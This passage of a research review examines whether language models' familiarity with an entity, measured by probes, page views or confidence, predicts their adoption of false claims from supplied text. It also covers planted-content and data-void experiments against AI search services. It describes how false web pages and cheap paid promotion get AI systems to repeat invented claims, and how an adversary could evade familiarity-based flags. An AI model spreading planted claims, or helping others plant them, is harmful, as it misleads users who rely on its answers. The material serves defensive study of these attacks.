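The researcher tests the probe on entities it was not trained on. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar entity gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so a probe with an AUC of 0.9 ranks nine out of ten such pairs correctly.

Researchers usually train a probe for every layer and report the best score, which can make a useless probe look good. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels of 84 athletes, so that there was nothing to learn, the best layer still scored about 0.65 on average and above 0.72 in one trial out of twenty. Probes trained on the real labels scored 0.99–1.00 at separating famous athletes from invented ones, well above what chance could produce.

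### Does the probe's score rise with popularity?

A probe can easily tell a famous footballer such as Robert Lewandowski from an invented one. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka tested whether a probe can also rank real entities by familiarity. The study used 240 invented names and 1,200 Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, grouped into ten levels by Polish Wikipedia page views. For each of twelve models, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the three most popular levels from the invented names.

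| Model family | Training in Polish | Rank correlation between probe score and page views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bielik (4 models) | Built for Polish | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM (3 models) | Existing models given further training on Polish text | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 (2 models) | Multilingual | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 (3 models) | Multilingual | −0.01 to 0.11 |

Model size didn't explain the difference, since Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters scored far below Bielik with 1.5 billion. Brzezinka also tested the models that two of the PLLuM models were built from. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other.

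The low figures for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 may not mean the probe failed. Qwen3-14B answered only 16% of questions correctly even about the most popular tenth of entities, so it may have had little knowledge for the probe to rank. Bielik-11B's accuracy, by contrast, rose from 6% for the least popular tenth to 68% for the most popular. Page views measure how well Polish readers know a Polish writer, and a model trained mostly on other languages may know hardly any Polish writers. The probe's training could have produced part of the correlation, because all its examples of familiar entities were popular, but this applies equally to all twelve models.

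#### Rare names and changes of wording

A probe might also react to unusual spelling rather than to unfamiliar people. In the largest model of each family, the probes separated real from invented entities with an AUC of 0.86–0.93. A simple classifier that used only the letters in each name reached 0.79, so much of the probes' apparent success could come from spelling.

The Bielik study has a better control because it also compared famous people and places with obscure real ones. Its probes separated famous from obscure athletes almost perfectly. But they also separated obscure athletes from invented ones with an AUC of 0.82–0.91, although the models should have known almost nothing about either group. The probes were therefore partly detecting something other than knowledge, perhaps how plausible a name looks.

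The wording of the question also matters. The Bielik study asked "who" a person is but "what" a city is. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on cities had an AUC of only 0.64 when applied to athletes. When Brzezinka used the same neutral question for writers and cities, probes trained on writers worked almost perfectly on cities in all four models, but probes trained on cities still did worse on writers.

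Changing the language of the question had less effect. Probes trained on questions in Polish or English kept 96–101% of their AUC when tested on questions in the other language. On entities that were not in their training set, probes for the Bielik models still kept 98–100%, but those for Gemma-4 kept only 74–93%. Neither test translated the names.

#### Changing the familiarity signal

Of the four largest models, only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer, so Brzezinka used it to test whether changing the signal changes refusals. The test covered 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka calculated the average difference between the model's activations for well-known athletes and for the others, then added multiples of that difference at one layer while the model answered.

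The model normally refused to answer questions about 24% of the well-known athletes, and a strong push toward "unfamiliar" raised this to 100%. It normally refused for 81% of the obscure real athletes and 64% of the invented ones, or 73% of the two groups together. A push toward "familiar" lowered that combined rate to zero, and the model then fluently invented biographies for every athlete in both groups.

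Brzezinka derived a second direction from a later layer by comparing refused questions with answered ones. Steering the model with it cut refusals for the unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%, but steering the opposite way hardly raised them. This direction was mostly different from the familiarity signal, so the model seems to represent recognition and refusal separately.

This is strong evidence that the familiarity signal can change refusals in Gemma-4-12B, but weaker evidence that it normally controls them. Brzezinka applied the change to every token of the answer and tested it on the same athletes used to find the signal. Che and Li's experiments also show that a large change can have effects that natural values don't.

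Refusals are a poor measure of familiarity. Gemma-4-12B refused 52–64% of the time when asked about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time when asked about cities. It seems to be especially cautious about biographies. The other three models never refused in 1,600 answers each, although probes could detect the familiarity signal in all three.

### Recognising a name and knowing facts about it

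The Bielik study shows most clearly what these probes miss. Each model gave five one-sentence answers about each of 42 famous athletes, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. The table shows the number of athletes for whom all five of a model's answers were correct.

| Bielik model | Probe AUC, famous or invented | All correct, strict judging | All correct, lenient judging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
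| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model recognised the famous names almost perfectly but could say very little about them without making a mistake. In a typical error, it identified Robert Lewandowski correctly but credited him with a world championship he never won. The strict judging marked some answers wrong only because they had been cut short, but even under the lenient judging, the model's answers passed for only six of the 42 athletes.

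The probes were much less reliable at predicting which famous athletes a model would describe correctly. The best result was an AUC of 0.93 in the largest model, which made mistakes about only nine athletes. In several other tests, the probe did no better than one trained on shuffled labels. The models in the family refused only twice in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, although the instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals.

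A probe's training labels therefore matter. Aijaz and colleagues trained a probe on known and unknown facts rather than real and invented names, and it predicted well whether a model could answer. But their facts also ranged from familiar to very obscure, which probably made the known and unknown ones easier to separate than right and wrong answers about famous athletes.

Semantic entropy has the opposite strengths to the probes. On the real entities in the later Polish study, it detected wrong answers with an AUC of 0.76–0.81 in the four largest models. It was much worse than the probes at telling real entities from invented ones, with an AUC of 0.48–0.75. It also requires several answers and another model to group them, whereas a probe gives its score from one reading of the question, before the model answers.

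| Measure | Access needed | What it measures | Known accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word frequency | Public text | How common a name is | Hard to check when training data are secret |
| Page views | Public statistics | Readers' interest | Correlation with training mentions: 0.76 overall, 0.10 among the rarest |
| Wikidata page counts | Public database | How many Wikimedia sites cover a subject | Similar to page views in one pilot |
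| Mentions in training text | Training data | Exposure to a name | 27–84% of matches correct with text search, over 97% with linked mentions |
| Subject and answer together | Training data | Exposure to a fact | Best count for predicting correct answers |
| Model's popularity comparisons | Answers | How popular the model judges a subject to be | Correlation with training mentions: 0.74–0.80 overall, 0.28–0.31 among the rarest |
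| Probability of the exact answer | Answer probabilities | Confidence in one wording | AUC of 0.69 for wrong answers |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | Whether answers agree | AUC of 0.66–0.81 for wrong answers |
| Estimated training count | Weights | Exposure to an answer's name | Within a factor of ten 49–65% of the time on a new model |
| Familiarity probe | Activations and labelled examples | Mainly whether the model recognises a name | AUC of 0.86–0.93 for real or invented; correlation with popularity from −0.01 to 0.57 |

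## Does low familiarity identify the subjects on which a model can be manipulated?

A measure of familiarity would be most useful if low scores identified, before a model read anything, the subjects on which a false text was likely to change its answer. The score would have to rank subjects by how often the model adopts false claims about them, which is harder than telling famous names from invented ones. The ranking would also have to hold for subjects and models not used to tune it, and outperform simpler rules, such as distrusting every document. No published test seems to cover all of these requirements, but a few cover some of them.

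### Flagging answers the model is unsure of

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether a model's confidence in its own answer predicts how it responds to a document that contradicts it. Six models answered 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, years, names and places. They answered first from memory and then with a document in which the researchers had altered the answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with the altered one about 60% of the time, and Claude Opus did so about 31% of the time.

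Three of the models also output the probability of each word they produced. These models switched to the document's answer more often when their original answer had a lower probability. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the type of question. Even at the steepest slope, the rate would differ by only 45 points between a probability of 0% and one of 100%. Wu and colleagues averaged the results within ten bands of probability, which hides how much individual questions vary.

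The signal was still informative enough to improve answers. Wu and colleagues compared a model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, and kept the answer that ranked higher relative to the model's usual confidence in each situation. Where either the model or the document was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. However, the rate at which GPT-4o kept a wrong answer that an accurate document would have corrected also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. Reverting at random to the answer given without the document, with the same rate of retained errors, gave an accuracy of only 57.5%. The method can't provide advance warning, because the model has to read the document first.

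One of the drug questions shows why it is hard to predict whether a model can be misled. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, but the reference answer was 30 mg. It kept its answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but switched to 45 mg when the document gave that dose. Whether the model can be misled on this question therefore depends on the false number as well as on the model's knowledge.

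*Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) instead measured how consistent a model's answers were when researchers reworded the question. The more consistent the answers, the more often the model kept them after reading a contradiction, and this held for several styles of evidence.

### Flagging answers the model does not have

In *FutureBench*, the closest successor to *ClashEval*, Lai and Huang (2026) first tested simply whether each model could answer questions about dated news events without being given any text. They called a question *known* if the model answered correctly and *unknown* if it answered wrongly or declined. They then showed the model a news-style passage supporting a false answer. The prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect and asked for the answer the model believed.

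The table covers 1,825 questions about events before the models' training data ended. The last two columns treat every unknown question as flagged and are calculated from Lai and Huang's rates and group sizes.

| Model | False answer adopted, known | False answer adopted, unknown | Share of adoptions flagged | Share of other questions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 76% | 40% | 9% |
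| o4-mini | 22% | 54% | 60% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 92% | 68% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 93% | 54% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 94% | 46% | 13% |

All five models yielded more often on questions they could not answer than on those they could, by 20 to 43 percentage points. This is some of the clearest support for the familiarity hypothesis in models from 2025. Low familiarity works less well as a warning sign, though. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer to about 779 questions, about 471 of which it had answered correctly on its own. GPT-4.1-mini yielded so often on all questions that flagging the unfamiliar ones could add little to the advice to distrust it generally.

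A single answer is also a rough test of what a model knows, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, both wrote the passages and graded the answers, although GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of its grades in a sample of 200.

Popularity does worse than this in the only results that allow a comparison. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, where models first answered and then read a contradiction, the three popularity groups were almost equal in size. Flagging the least popular third would have caught between 33% and 40% of the switches to a false answer, depending on the model, compared with 33% for flagging a third of the questions at random. When the models read the false sentence without answering first, most of them followed it almost every time, regardless of popularity. Only Llama 4 Maverick showed a clear difference, following it 95% of the time for the least popular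 third and 72% for the most popular.

#### The same question under another instruction

Lai and Huang's prompt invited the models to disagree with the passage, and the flag may depend on that invitation. Jeripity Venkata's prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer but did not invite disagreement. With this reminder, Llama followed the false sentence on 83% of the questions it had first got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. For the other four models, the two rates differed by less than 5 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

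Instructions can also remove most of the protection that knowledge gives. In another version of their test, Lai and Huang told the models to check whether the passage was trustworthy but to use it as the main basis for the answer. o4-mini then adopted false answers on 82% of known questions, up from 22%, and on 95% of unknown ones, up from 54%. A developer who had set a threshold under the first prompt would have been wrong to treat the known questions as fairly safe under the second.

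Whether a model points out that a text conflicts with its own answer may be a more direct sign of how easily it can be manipulated than its familiarity with the subject. Luo and colleagues found that every model they tested was much more likely to keep its own answer when it pointed out the conflict to the user. But Gemini and the Qwen models sometimes pointed out the conflict and adopted the false answer anyway. The sign is also specific to one response, so it can't be used to identify in advance which subjects need protection.

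### A threshold for when to search

The first practical use of a familiarity flag was to decide when a model should look something up. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built 14,000 questions from Wikidata, covering 16 kinds of fact, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. A version of GPT-3, answering from memory, got only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects right.

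Giving the model a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph helped most on unpopular subjects. Across all the questions, it turned 17% of the answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. When an answer went from right to wrong, the paragraph contained the correct answer only 14% of the time, compared with 42% overall.

Mallen and colleagues therefore had the model read a retrieved paragraph when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold, and answer from memory otherwise. The best version, which also had the model write some background for itself, answered 46.5% of the questions correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than the best method that treated all questions alike.

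This rule sends a model to outside text on the subjects where it is least able to check that text. The rule made sense when the source was Wikipedia, because the main danger was an irrelevant paragraph. On the open web, a low familiarity score is a reason to search, because the model lacks the answer, but also a reason to doubt the result, because the model cannot check it. Deciding how far to trust the result therefore requires information about the source as well as the score.

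Mallen and colleagues also had to tune the threshold separately for each kind of fact, using questions set aside for tuning. Small models did best when they searched almost every time, while GPT-3, with one of the retrieval methods, searched on only 40% of questions. For questions about which country something is in, accuracy was high and showed no trend with popularity, probably because models can often guess a country from a name. A threshold tuned on questions about film directors would therefore work poorly for questions about countries, even in the same model.

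### How many warnings would be right?

Suppose a model can be manipulated on 100 of 1,000 subjects. A flag based on low familiarity catches 70 of them but also wrongly flags 270 of the other 900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulable | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Not manipulable | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 340 flags (21%) are right. That is about twice the 10% expected from picking subjects at random, so the flag could help a team decide what to check first. It would be a poor reason to block an answer, since about four out of five blocked answers would have been safe. It would also miss 30 subjects on which the model can be manipulated, and users might wrongly feel reassured about those.

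The invented rates are close to some of the real ones in *FutureBench*. If the flag instead had GPT-5.1's rates of 40% and 9%, it would flag about 120 of the 1,000 subjects. About 40 of those flags would be correct, and the flag would miss 60 manipulable subjects. The proportion of correct flags also depends on how many subjects the model can be manipulated on. If that were 43% of subjects, as it was for GPT-5.1 on *FutureBench*'s questions, the original rates of 70% and 30% would make 63% of the flags correct.

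A continuous familiarity score can be an even weaker predictor. Du and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.23 between familiarity and susceptibility, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. If both quantities followed a joint normal distribution, ranking two randomly chosen entities by familiarity would put them in the right order of susceptibility about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Susceptibility is also only a proxy for the adoption of false claims, which is what a warning has to predict.

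### Familiar names and unfamiliar facts

Most measures of familiarity score a name, but a misleading text deceives a model about a particular fact. A company's name may be among the best known in a model's training data even if its support phone number rarely or never appears there. A flag based on the company's name would mark a question about the number as safe. Brzezinka's smallest model showed the same gap between recognising famous athletes and knowing facts about them.

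*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared the two kinds of familiarity as predictors of deference. It tested eight models or versions of models on the 100 most viewed and 100 least viewed subjects in a pool of questions. Each model answered a question, read a false claim, reasoned about it, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and answered again.

Among the least viewed subjects, a model's confidence predicted whether it would follow the false claim, but page views did not. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of following the claim by about 38%. Confidence was slightly higher when the model had known the fact at the start, but this accounted for only about 2% of the variation in confidence.

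These results favour measuring knowledge of the fact, with two reservations. The study had limited this group to very obscure subjects, so page views varied little and had little chance to predict anything. And the models rated their confidence after reading the false claim, so the rating may partly reflect the answer they were about to give. Over the whole study, the ratings of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama followed page views more closely than they followed whether the model knew the fact. A flag based on these models' stated confidence would therefore miss some of the same cases as a flag based on names.

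Some newer methods work with facts from the start. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), for instance, attaches a learned confidence to each fact a model states.

#### Well-known subjects with new facts

A flag based on how familiar a name is also fails when a familiar subject changes. Lai and Huang included 1,802 questions about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the models' training data ended. Without a passage, the models answered only 1–10% of them correctly. When given a false passage and the prompt that invited disagreement, they adopted the false answer 72–94% of the time. GPT-5.1's rate was 92%, compared with 43% for the earlier events. The two sets of questions also differ in topic and difficulty, so the date may not explain the whole difference.

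For these questions, the date of the event would be a simple additional flag. It would be easy to apply when a question names a date, but much harder when someone asks who runs a company without knowing that the chief executive resigned last week. The flag would also cover the questions on which models most need to read a passage. When the passage was true, the same models answered 72–87% of the newer questions correctly.

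Knowing the particular fact does not always protect a model from manipulation either. Without a passage to read, o4-mini correctly dated the end of support for Windows 10 to 14 October 2025. When told to treat a passage as the main basis for its answer, it gave the passage's false date of 10 October 2028. Lai and Huang found 31 such cases among the newer questions. For these, they asked the model to state what it knew, compare it with the passage and then answer. It still adopted the false answer in 27 of them, without mentioning its earlier answer or any conflict.

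#### People who share a name

If an obscure person shares a famous person's name, the model may instead ignore a correct text because it confuses the two. A flag based on the name would also give the obscure person the famous person's score. Page views could distinguish them, but only after someone had worked out which person the question meant.

*Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) tested models on shared names with 5,152 questions drawn from Wikipedia. One asks for the occupation of George Washington, a name shared by the US president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. Given a passage about one of the people or things with the shared name, eleven models gave the passage's answer 92–98% of the time. This is evidence against the worry, at least for a single correct passage, although the paper does not report separate results for obscure people with famous namesakes.

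The models did much worse when they read the passages about all the namesakes together, giving a complete answer only 10–84% of the time. An answer counted as complete only if it covered every namesake, so many of the failures may be omissions. In the George Washington example, the model described only the president. Adding worked examples that pointed out the conflict raised most of the scores, to between 34% and 86%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

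Shared names may also make it easier for a model to accept a false claim, by letting it assume that the claim is about someone or something else. In Jeripity Venkata's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read that Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer known for discovering comets, was a politician. It correctly recalled the comets, suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki, and accepted the claim. Llama 4 Maverick read that The Hague was in Douglas County and described a village of that name in Nebraska that does not exist. Both models recognised the name but still adopted the false statement, without giving up what they knew about the famous person or place.

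### An adversary who knows the flag

All these tests used questions that researchers had sampled without trying to defeat a flag. An adversary who knew that a defence relied on popular names could target a little-known fact about a popular subject, which the flag would miss. Page views are public, and anyone who can use a model can test which questions it answers correctly.

In *FutureBench*, false passages succeeded on 22–74% of the questions that the model could already answer, depending on the model. An adversary who used only those questions would never trigger a flag for unknown answers. Success rates were higher on the questions that would be flagged, but for GPT-4.1-mini, avoiding them would lower the adversary's rate only from 94% to 74%. A flag's average accuracy on sampled questions therefore overstates how well it protects against someone who knows how it works.

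Measures that depend on a model's internal activations would be harder for an outsider to predict, but an adversary could still learn from which answers a system flagged. Jeripity Venkata raises a related concern that stated confidence could become less informative if developers trained models to sound well calibrated. Publishing a list of flagged subjects would also be risky, because an adversary could use an accurate list to find where false text works best.

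### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would separate familiarity with a subject from knowledge of a particular fact about it. It would need four groups of questions, covering well-known facts about famous subjects, obscure facts about famous subjects, facts the model knows about obscure subjects, and facts it does not know about obscure subjects. Each group should include several types of fact, and separate sets should cover recent events and subjects that share a name. For every question, the researchers would record page views, confidence, consistency and a familiarity probe's score before giving the model anything to read. They would also ask each question many times, since one correct answer may be luck.

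*FutureBench* already supplies much of the material for the next step. For each question, Lai and Huang wrote three passages of similar length, one supporting the true answer, one supporting a false answer and one containing no answer. Without the true passages, a model that rejected everything would look perfectly safe. The passages without an answer show whether the model invents one. Graders should record refusals and unrelated errors separately from cases where the model adopts the false answer.

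Each question should also have several false answers that people have rated as about equally plausible. GPT-4o's response to the altered drug doses shows that one false value can persuade a model when another does not. In Jeripity Venkata's questions, random selection produced some absurd claims, including that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the US senator Rand Paul. If the absurd claims were mostly about famous subjects, familiarity would seem to protect models more than it does.

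Whether a model repeats a false claim also depends on the other documents it is given. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that models with no other source repeated a false entry in 97–99% of tests. With a true entry beside it, they gave only the false answer in 15% of tests and both answers in another 29%. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o replaced correct answers with the false one 38% of the time, down from 58%. Obscure subjects usually have fewer documents, so the experiment should give famous and obscure subjects the same number. Otherwise, its results could reflect a lack of competing documents rather than a lack of knowledge in the model.

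The researchers would fix each flag's threshold on one set of subjects, types of fact and models, and then test it on others, using more than one instruction. A separate team that knew the flag could choose some of the test questions to evade it. The researchers would also need to repeat the tests as new models appeared, on both the original questions and newer events, as Lai and Huang recommend for *FutureBench*.

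The main test would compare each familiarity score with simpler predictors, such as the type of fact, the date of the event and the model's overall rate of adopting false answers. If page views didn't improve the predictions once the researchers knew whether the model could answer, the only advantage of a flag based on names would be that it is easy to compute. If a measure of knowledge of the fact still ranked new questions correctly on new models, and kept working when the other team tried to evade it, that would be good evidence that low familiarity identifies where a model can be manipulated.

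## What happens when someone publishes false content on an unfamiliar subject?

Most of the experiments described so far gave a model a false text directly. On the open web, somebody has to publish the text, a search tool has to find it, and the model has to use it rather than the other search results. *Planted content* is text that someone publishes so that an AI system will retrieve it and repeat its claims. It presumably works best where nobody else has written anything, so research on planted content often starts from the idea of a data void.

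### Data voids

The standard account of data voids in search engines is a 2019 report by Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd for the research institute Data & Society. A search engine ranks whatever pages match a query, so if few reliable pages match, unreliable ones rise to the top. Golebiewski and boyd identified five ways to exploit this, and *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to AI systems that search the web.

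Some voids open suddenly, as happened after the mass shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017. People searched for the town's name before officials had released information, and found pages blaming left-wing groups. Other voids depend on the words people search for. Someone can popularise a term, such as "crisis actors", publish pages about it and encourage people to look it up. Reliable writers can stop using an old term that people still search for. Two phrases for the same thing can lead to different pages, as "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" did in 2018. And a loaded question such as "did the Holocaust happen?" can bring up deniers' pages if few reliable pages address it in those terms.

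A data void therefore exists for a particular query, not for a whole subject. Historians have written a great deal about the Holocaust, but little of it may match that question. A void can also concern a single obscure fact about a famous company or person.

Guerra and colleagues give the example of a parent who asks whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. The supplement is a hoax, and its promoter wrote the only pages about it. On a page of search results, the parent would see a few odd blogs and no medical sites, and might become suspicious. A chatbot reads the same pages and writes a fluent paragraph with a few citations, much like its answer about aspirin. The parent can't tell how little the search found unless the answer mentions it.

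### One false page on each of 56 subjects

Guerra and colleagues tested how often false pages on unfamiliar subjects get into AI answers. They invented 56 harmless claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, and published one web page about each. To check for existing information, they had ChatGPT look up each subject, and in most cases they kept the subject only if ChatGPT found little or nothing.

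Twenty-five days after publishing the pages, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims. They asked each question in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 responses. They took the pages down afterwards.

Planted content appeared in 156 of the responses, or 31%. The rate depended heavily on how easily search systems could find the site, because even on an unfamiliar subject, a page can't mislead a model unless a search returns it. Pages on the least visible sites appeared in none of 135 responses, while the others appeared in 42%.

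The kind of void mattered too. The rates in the table are calculated from the paper's results for individual claims.

| Kind of void | Example of a planted claim | Responses with planted content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking news | Small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red | 49% |
| New term | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones" are spaces without sensors or tracking | 33% |
| Outdated term | "Heart balm actions", an old kind of lawsuit, now protect pregnant women's emotional security | 29% |
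| Renamed concept | "Dual-proof login", which is two-factor authentication under another name | 27% |
| Loaded question | Governments use 5G towers to move people to rural areas | 19% |

After adjusting for visibility and other factors, Guerra and colleagues found that breaking news had 3.6 times the average odds of planted content appearing, while loaded questions had 0.29 times the average odds. The odds for the other three kinds did not differ reliably from the average.

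This ranking doesn't fit a simple version of the familiarity hypothesis, which would predict that terms the researchers had just made up would do best, because no model could have learned anything about them. Breaking-news claims did better, although they attached an invented detail to a real event that other pages also covered. Guerra and colleagues suggest that these claims benefit from being recent and linked to a real event, and that loaded questions may make models more cautious, but they tested neither idea. The relocation story may also be implausible given what models have learned about 5G towers. It never appeared in an answer, even though it was on one of the most visible sites.

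How often a claim appeared varied more than the averages suggest. Eight of the 41 claims on the more visible sites never appeared, while a claim about green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi appeared in all nine responses. After accounting for the factors they measured, the researchers attributed 37% of the remaining variation to unknown differences between the claims.

#### Appearing in an answer and being believed

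The 31% counts all responses in which planted content appeared, whether or not the model endorsed it. In 28.6% of responses, the answer linked to the planted page. In another 1.4%, the page appeared only in a list of sources, and in 1.0% the answer used the page's content without a link. An answer that linked to the page but added that nobody else supported its claim would count as a success for the attacker.

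Guerra and colleagues checked the 149 responses that cited or used planted content for any sign of doubt, such as "unverified" or "not an official source". Forty of them (26.8%) included one. The other 109, about 22% of all 504 responses, presented planted content without a warning. That 22% is probably a better estimate of how often an answer might mislead someone, but some of these answers may have cited the page without asserting its claim.

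A user's scepticism made little difference to whether planted content appeared. It appeared in 28% of responses to sceptical questions and 34% of responses to excited ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Scepticism did make warnings more likely. Of the responses with planted content, 41% included a warning when the question was sceptical, compared with 16% when it was neutral. Rewording neutral questions to include more phrases from the planted page raised the share of responses with planted content from 31% to 39%, so someone who has already picked up part of a false story may be more likely to find a page that confirms it.

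Before publishing anything, the researchers also asked ChatGPT about 23 of the subjects. ChatGPT denied the claim in 17 cases and connected it with existing ideas in the other six, adding unsupported statements in three of those. So in most cases, including an invented claim in the question was not enough to make the model go along with it, though a single planted page was later enough to change many answers.

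All of these rates apply to cases where somebody has already led the user to ask about the planted claim, so they are of little use for estimating how often ordinary users would come across such a page.

### Repeating a claim or only citing it

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published articles on three subjects and asked ten Chinese and Western AI search services about them every day for a week. Each article contained distinctive names and figures that they could recognise in an answer. They measured separately whether an answer cited a planted article and whether it repeated the article's claims.

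One subject was an invented concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduced cavitation in fuel tanks by 94.7%. Another was whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, a matter of opinion that people had already discussed at length. The last was an invented product, a split ergonomic keyboard.

| Subject | Services that cited a planted article | Answers citing one, after the first citation | Answers repeating a planted claim, after the first citation |
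| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion topic | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages exclude services that never cited an article on the subject and answers given before a service's first citation, so they show what happens once a service has found the planted content. Over the whole week and all three subjects, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted claim. If the answers were spread evenly across the subjects, about a fifth of those on the invented concept repeated a planted claim.

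The low figure for the opinion topic is to be expected if existing pages compete with planted ones. The keyboard result is harder to explain. Neither the keyboard nor the protocol existed before the experiment, so the models had equally little information about both, but the services repeated claims about the protocol roughly seven times as often.

The two averages come from different sets of services, but this doesn't explain the gap, which also appears within individual services. Doubao, a Chinese service, repeated claims in 66% of its 35 answers about the protocol and 3% of its 35 answers about the keyboard. Wenxin, the only service to cite articles on all three subjects, repeated claims in 48% of its answers about the protocol, 13% of those about the keyboard and 7% of those about programmers.

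The questions may explain more of the difference between the protocol and the keyboard. Liu and colleagues asked what the Cactus Gravity Protocol was, how people used it and how it compared with alternatives. They asked whether the keyboard suited a particular situation, how it compared with others and whether to buy it. A model can draw on many existing pages to advise someone about keyboards, but it can hardly define the protocol without the planted article. A new subject may therefore leave a model without other sources for some questions but not for others. The researchers did not test this, and they note that the subject, the amount of competing material and the purpose of the questions all changed together. Still, the result shows that novelty alone can't account for how often a model repeats planted claims.

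#### Ten more invented subjects

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a bookstore, a television show and a toy. Across 2,100 answers, covering the whole week and all ten services, 32.4% cited a planted article and 28.8% repeated a planted claim. The corresponding figures in the main experiment were much lower, at 17.5% and 7.5%. The researchers used the earlier results to decide where to publish, which may explain part of the difference.

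The share of answers repeating a claim ranged from 0% to 56% across the ten subjects. The subject at 0% was a scented storage box, and the services seem to have misread its name and searched for something else. The three consumer products (the box, the toy and a smart door latch) averaged 11%, and the other seven subjects averaged 36%. This fits the keyboard's low result of 4.7%, although three products are too few to establish a rule. The toy and the latch were at 17–18%, so not every invented product has a rate as low as the keyboard's.

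#### Citations without claims, and citations without pages

Some services cited planted articles without repeating their distinctive claims. Perplexity cited an article about the protocol in 37% of answers after its first citation but never repeated any of the planted claims. Google's AI search cited one in 45% of answers and repeated a claim in 6%. The 31% that Guerra and colleagues report therefore calls for caution, because they counted a link in the text of an answer as a success. An answer can also repeat a claim in order to question it rather than endorse it.

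AI services can also keep citing a page after it is deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles on the eleventh day of a longer run. The number of citations fell, but Doubao kept citing the deleted articles about the protocol for the remaining four days. The services may have kept copies of the pages or been slow to update their search indexes.

Marketing firms already sell this kind of publishing, often under the name *generative engine optimisation*. The researchers paid one firm $14 to promote an invented scientific technique. The firm published 13 posts in under half an hour, and an hour later Doubao cited one of them and repeated its claims. This single purchase shows that the cost can be very low, but not how often such services succeed.

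### Little knowledge or little competition?

A planted page on an unfamiliar subject may succeed because the model learned too little about the subject to discount the page, or because the search found too little to contradict it. These conditions usually occur together because models learn largely from the web. If few pages mention a subject, the training text contains little about it and a search returns little.

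They can also occur separately, as these examples show.

| | Many reliable pages match the question | Few reliable pages match the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The model knows the subject well** | The capital of Poland | Two-factor authentication, asked about as "dual-proof login" |
| **The model knows little** | A World Cup final played after training ended | The Cactus Gravity Protocol |

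A model that had learned more about the subject might resist a false page even when its search found nothing else, and new reliable pages might protect a model that had learned nothing about it.

Experiments that control what a model reads suggest that its prior knowledge and its access to other documents both affect whether it accepts false content. In *FutureBench*, models read only one false passage, and they accepted its claim more often when they did not know the answer. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o gave up correct answers less often when it read related documents alongside the false one.

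Neither experiment on the live web separates the effect of a model's thin knowledge from the effect of having few competing pages. Guerra and colleagues came closest by comparing renamed concepts with new terms. The models presumably knew a lot about two-factor authentication, which was renamed "dual-proof login", and nothing about "algorithmic sanctuary zones", a new term, while the web had almost no pages using either phrase. Planted content appeared in 27% of responses about renamed concepts and 33% of those about new terms. The familiarity hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction, but neither rate can be distinguished from the study's average. Renamed concepts may also have faced more competition, because a search for "dual-proof login" can return pages about two-factor authentication.

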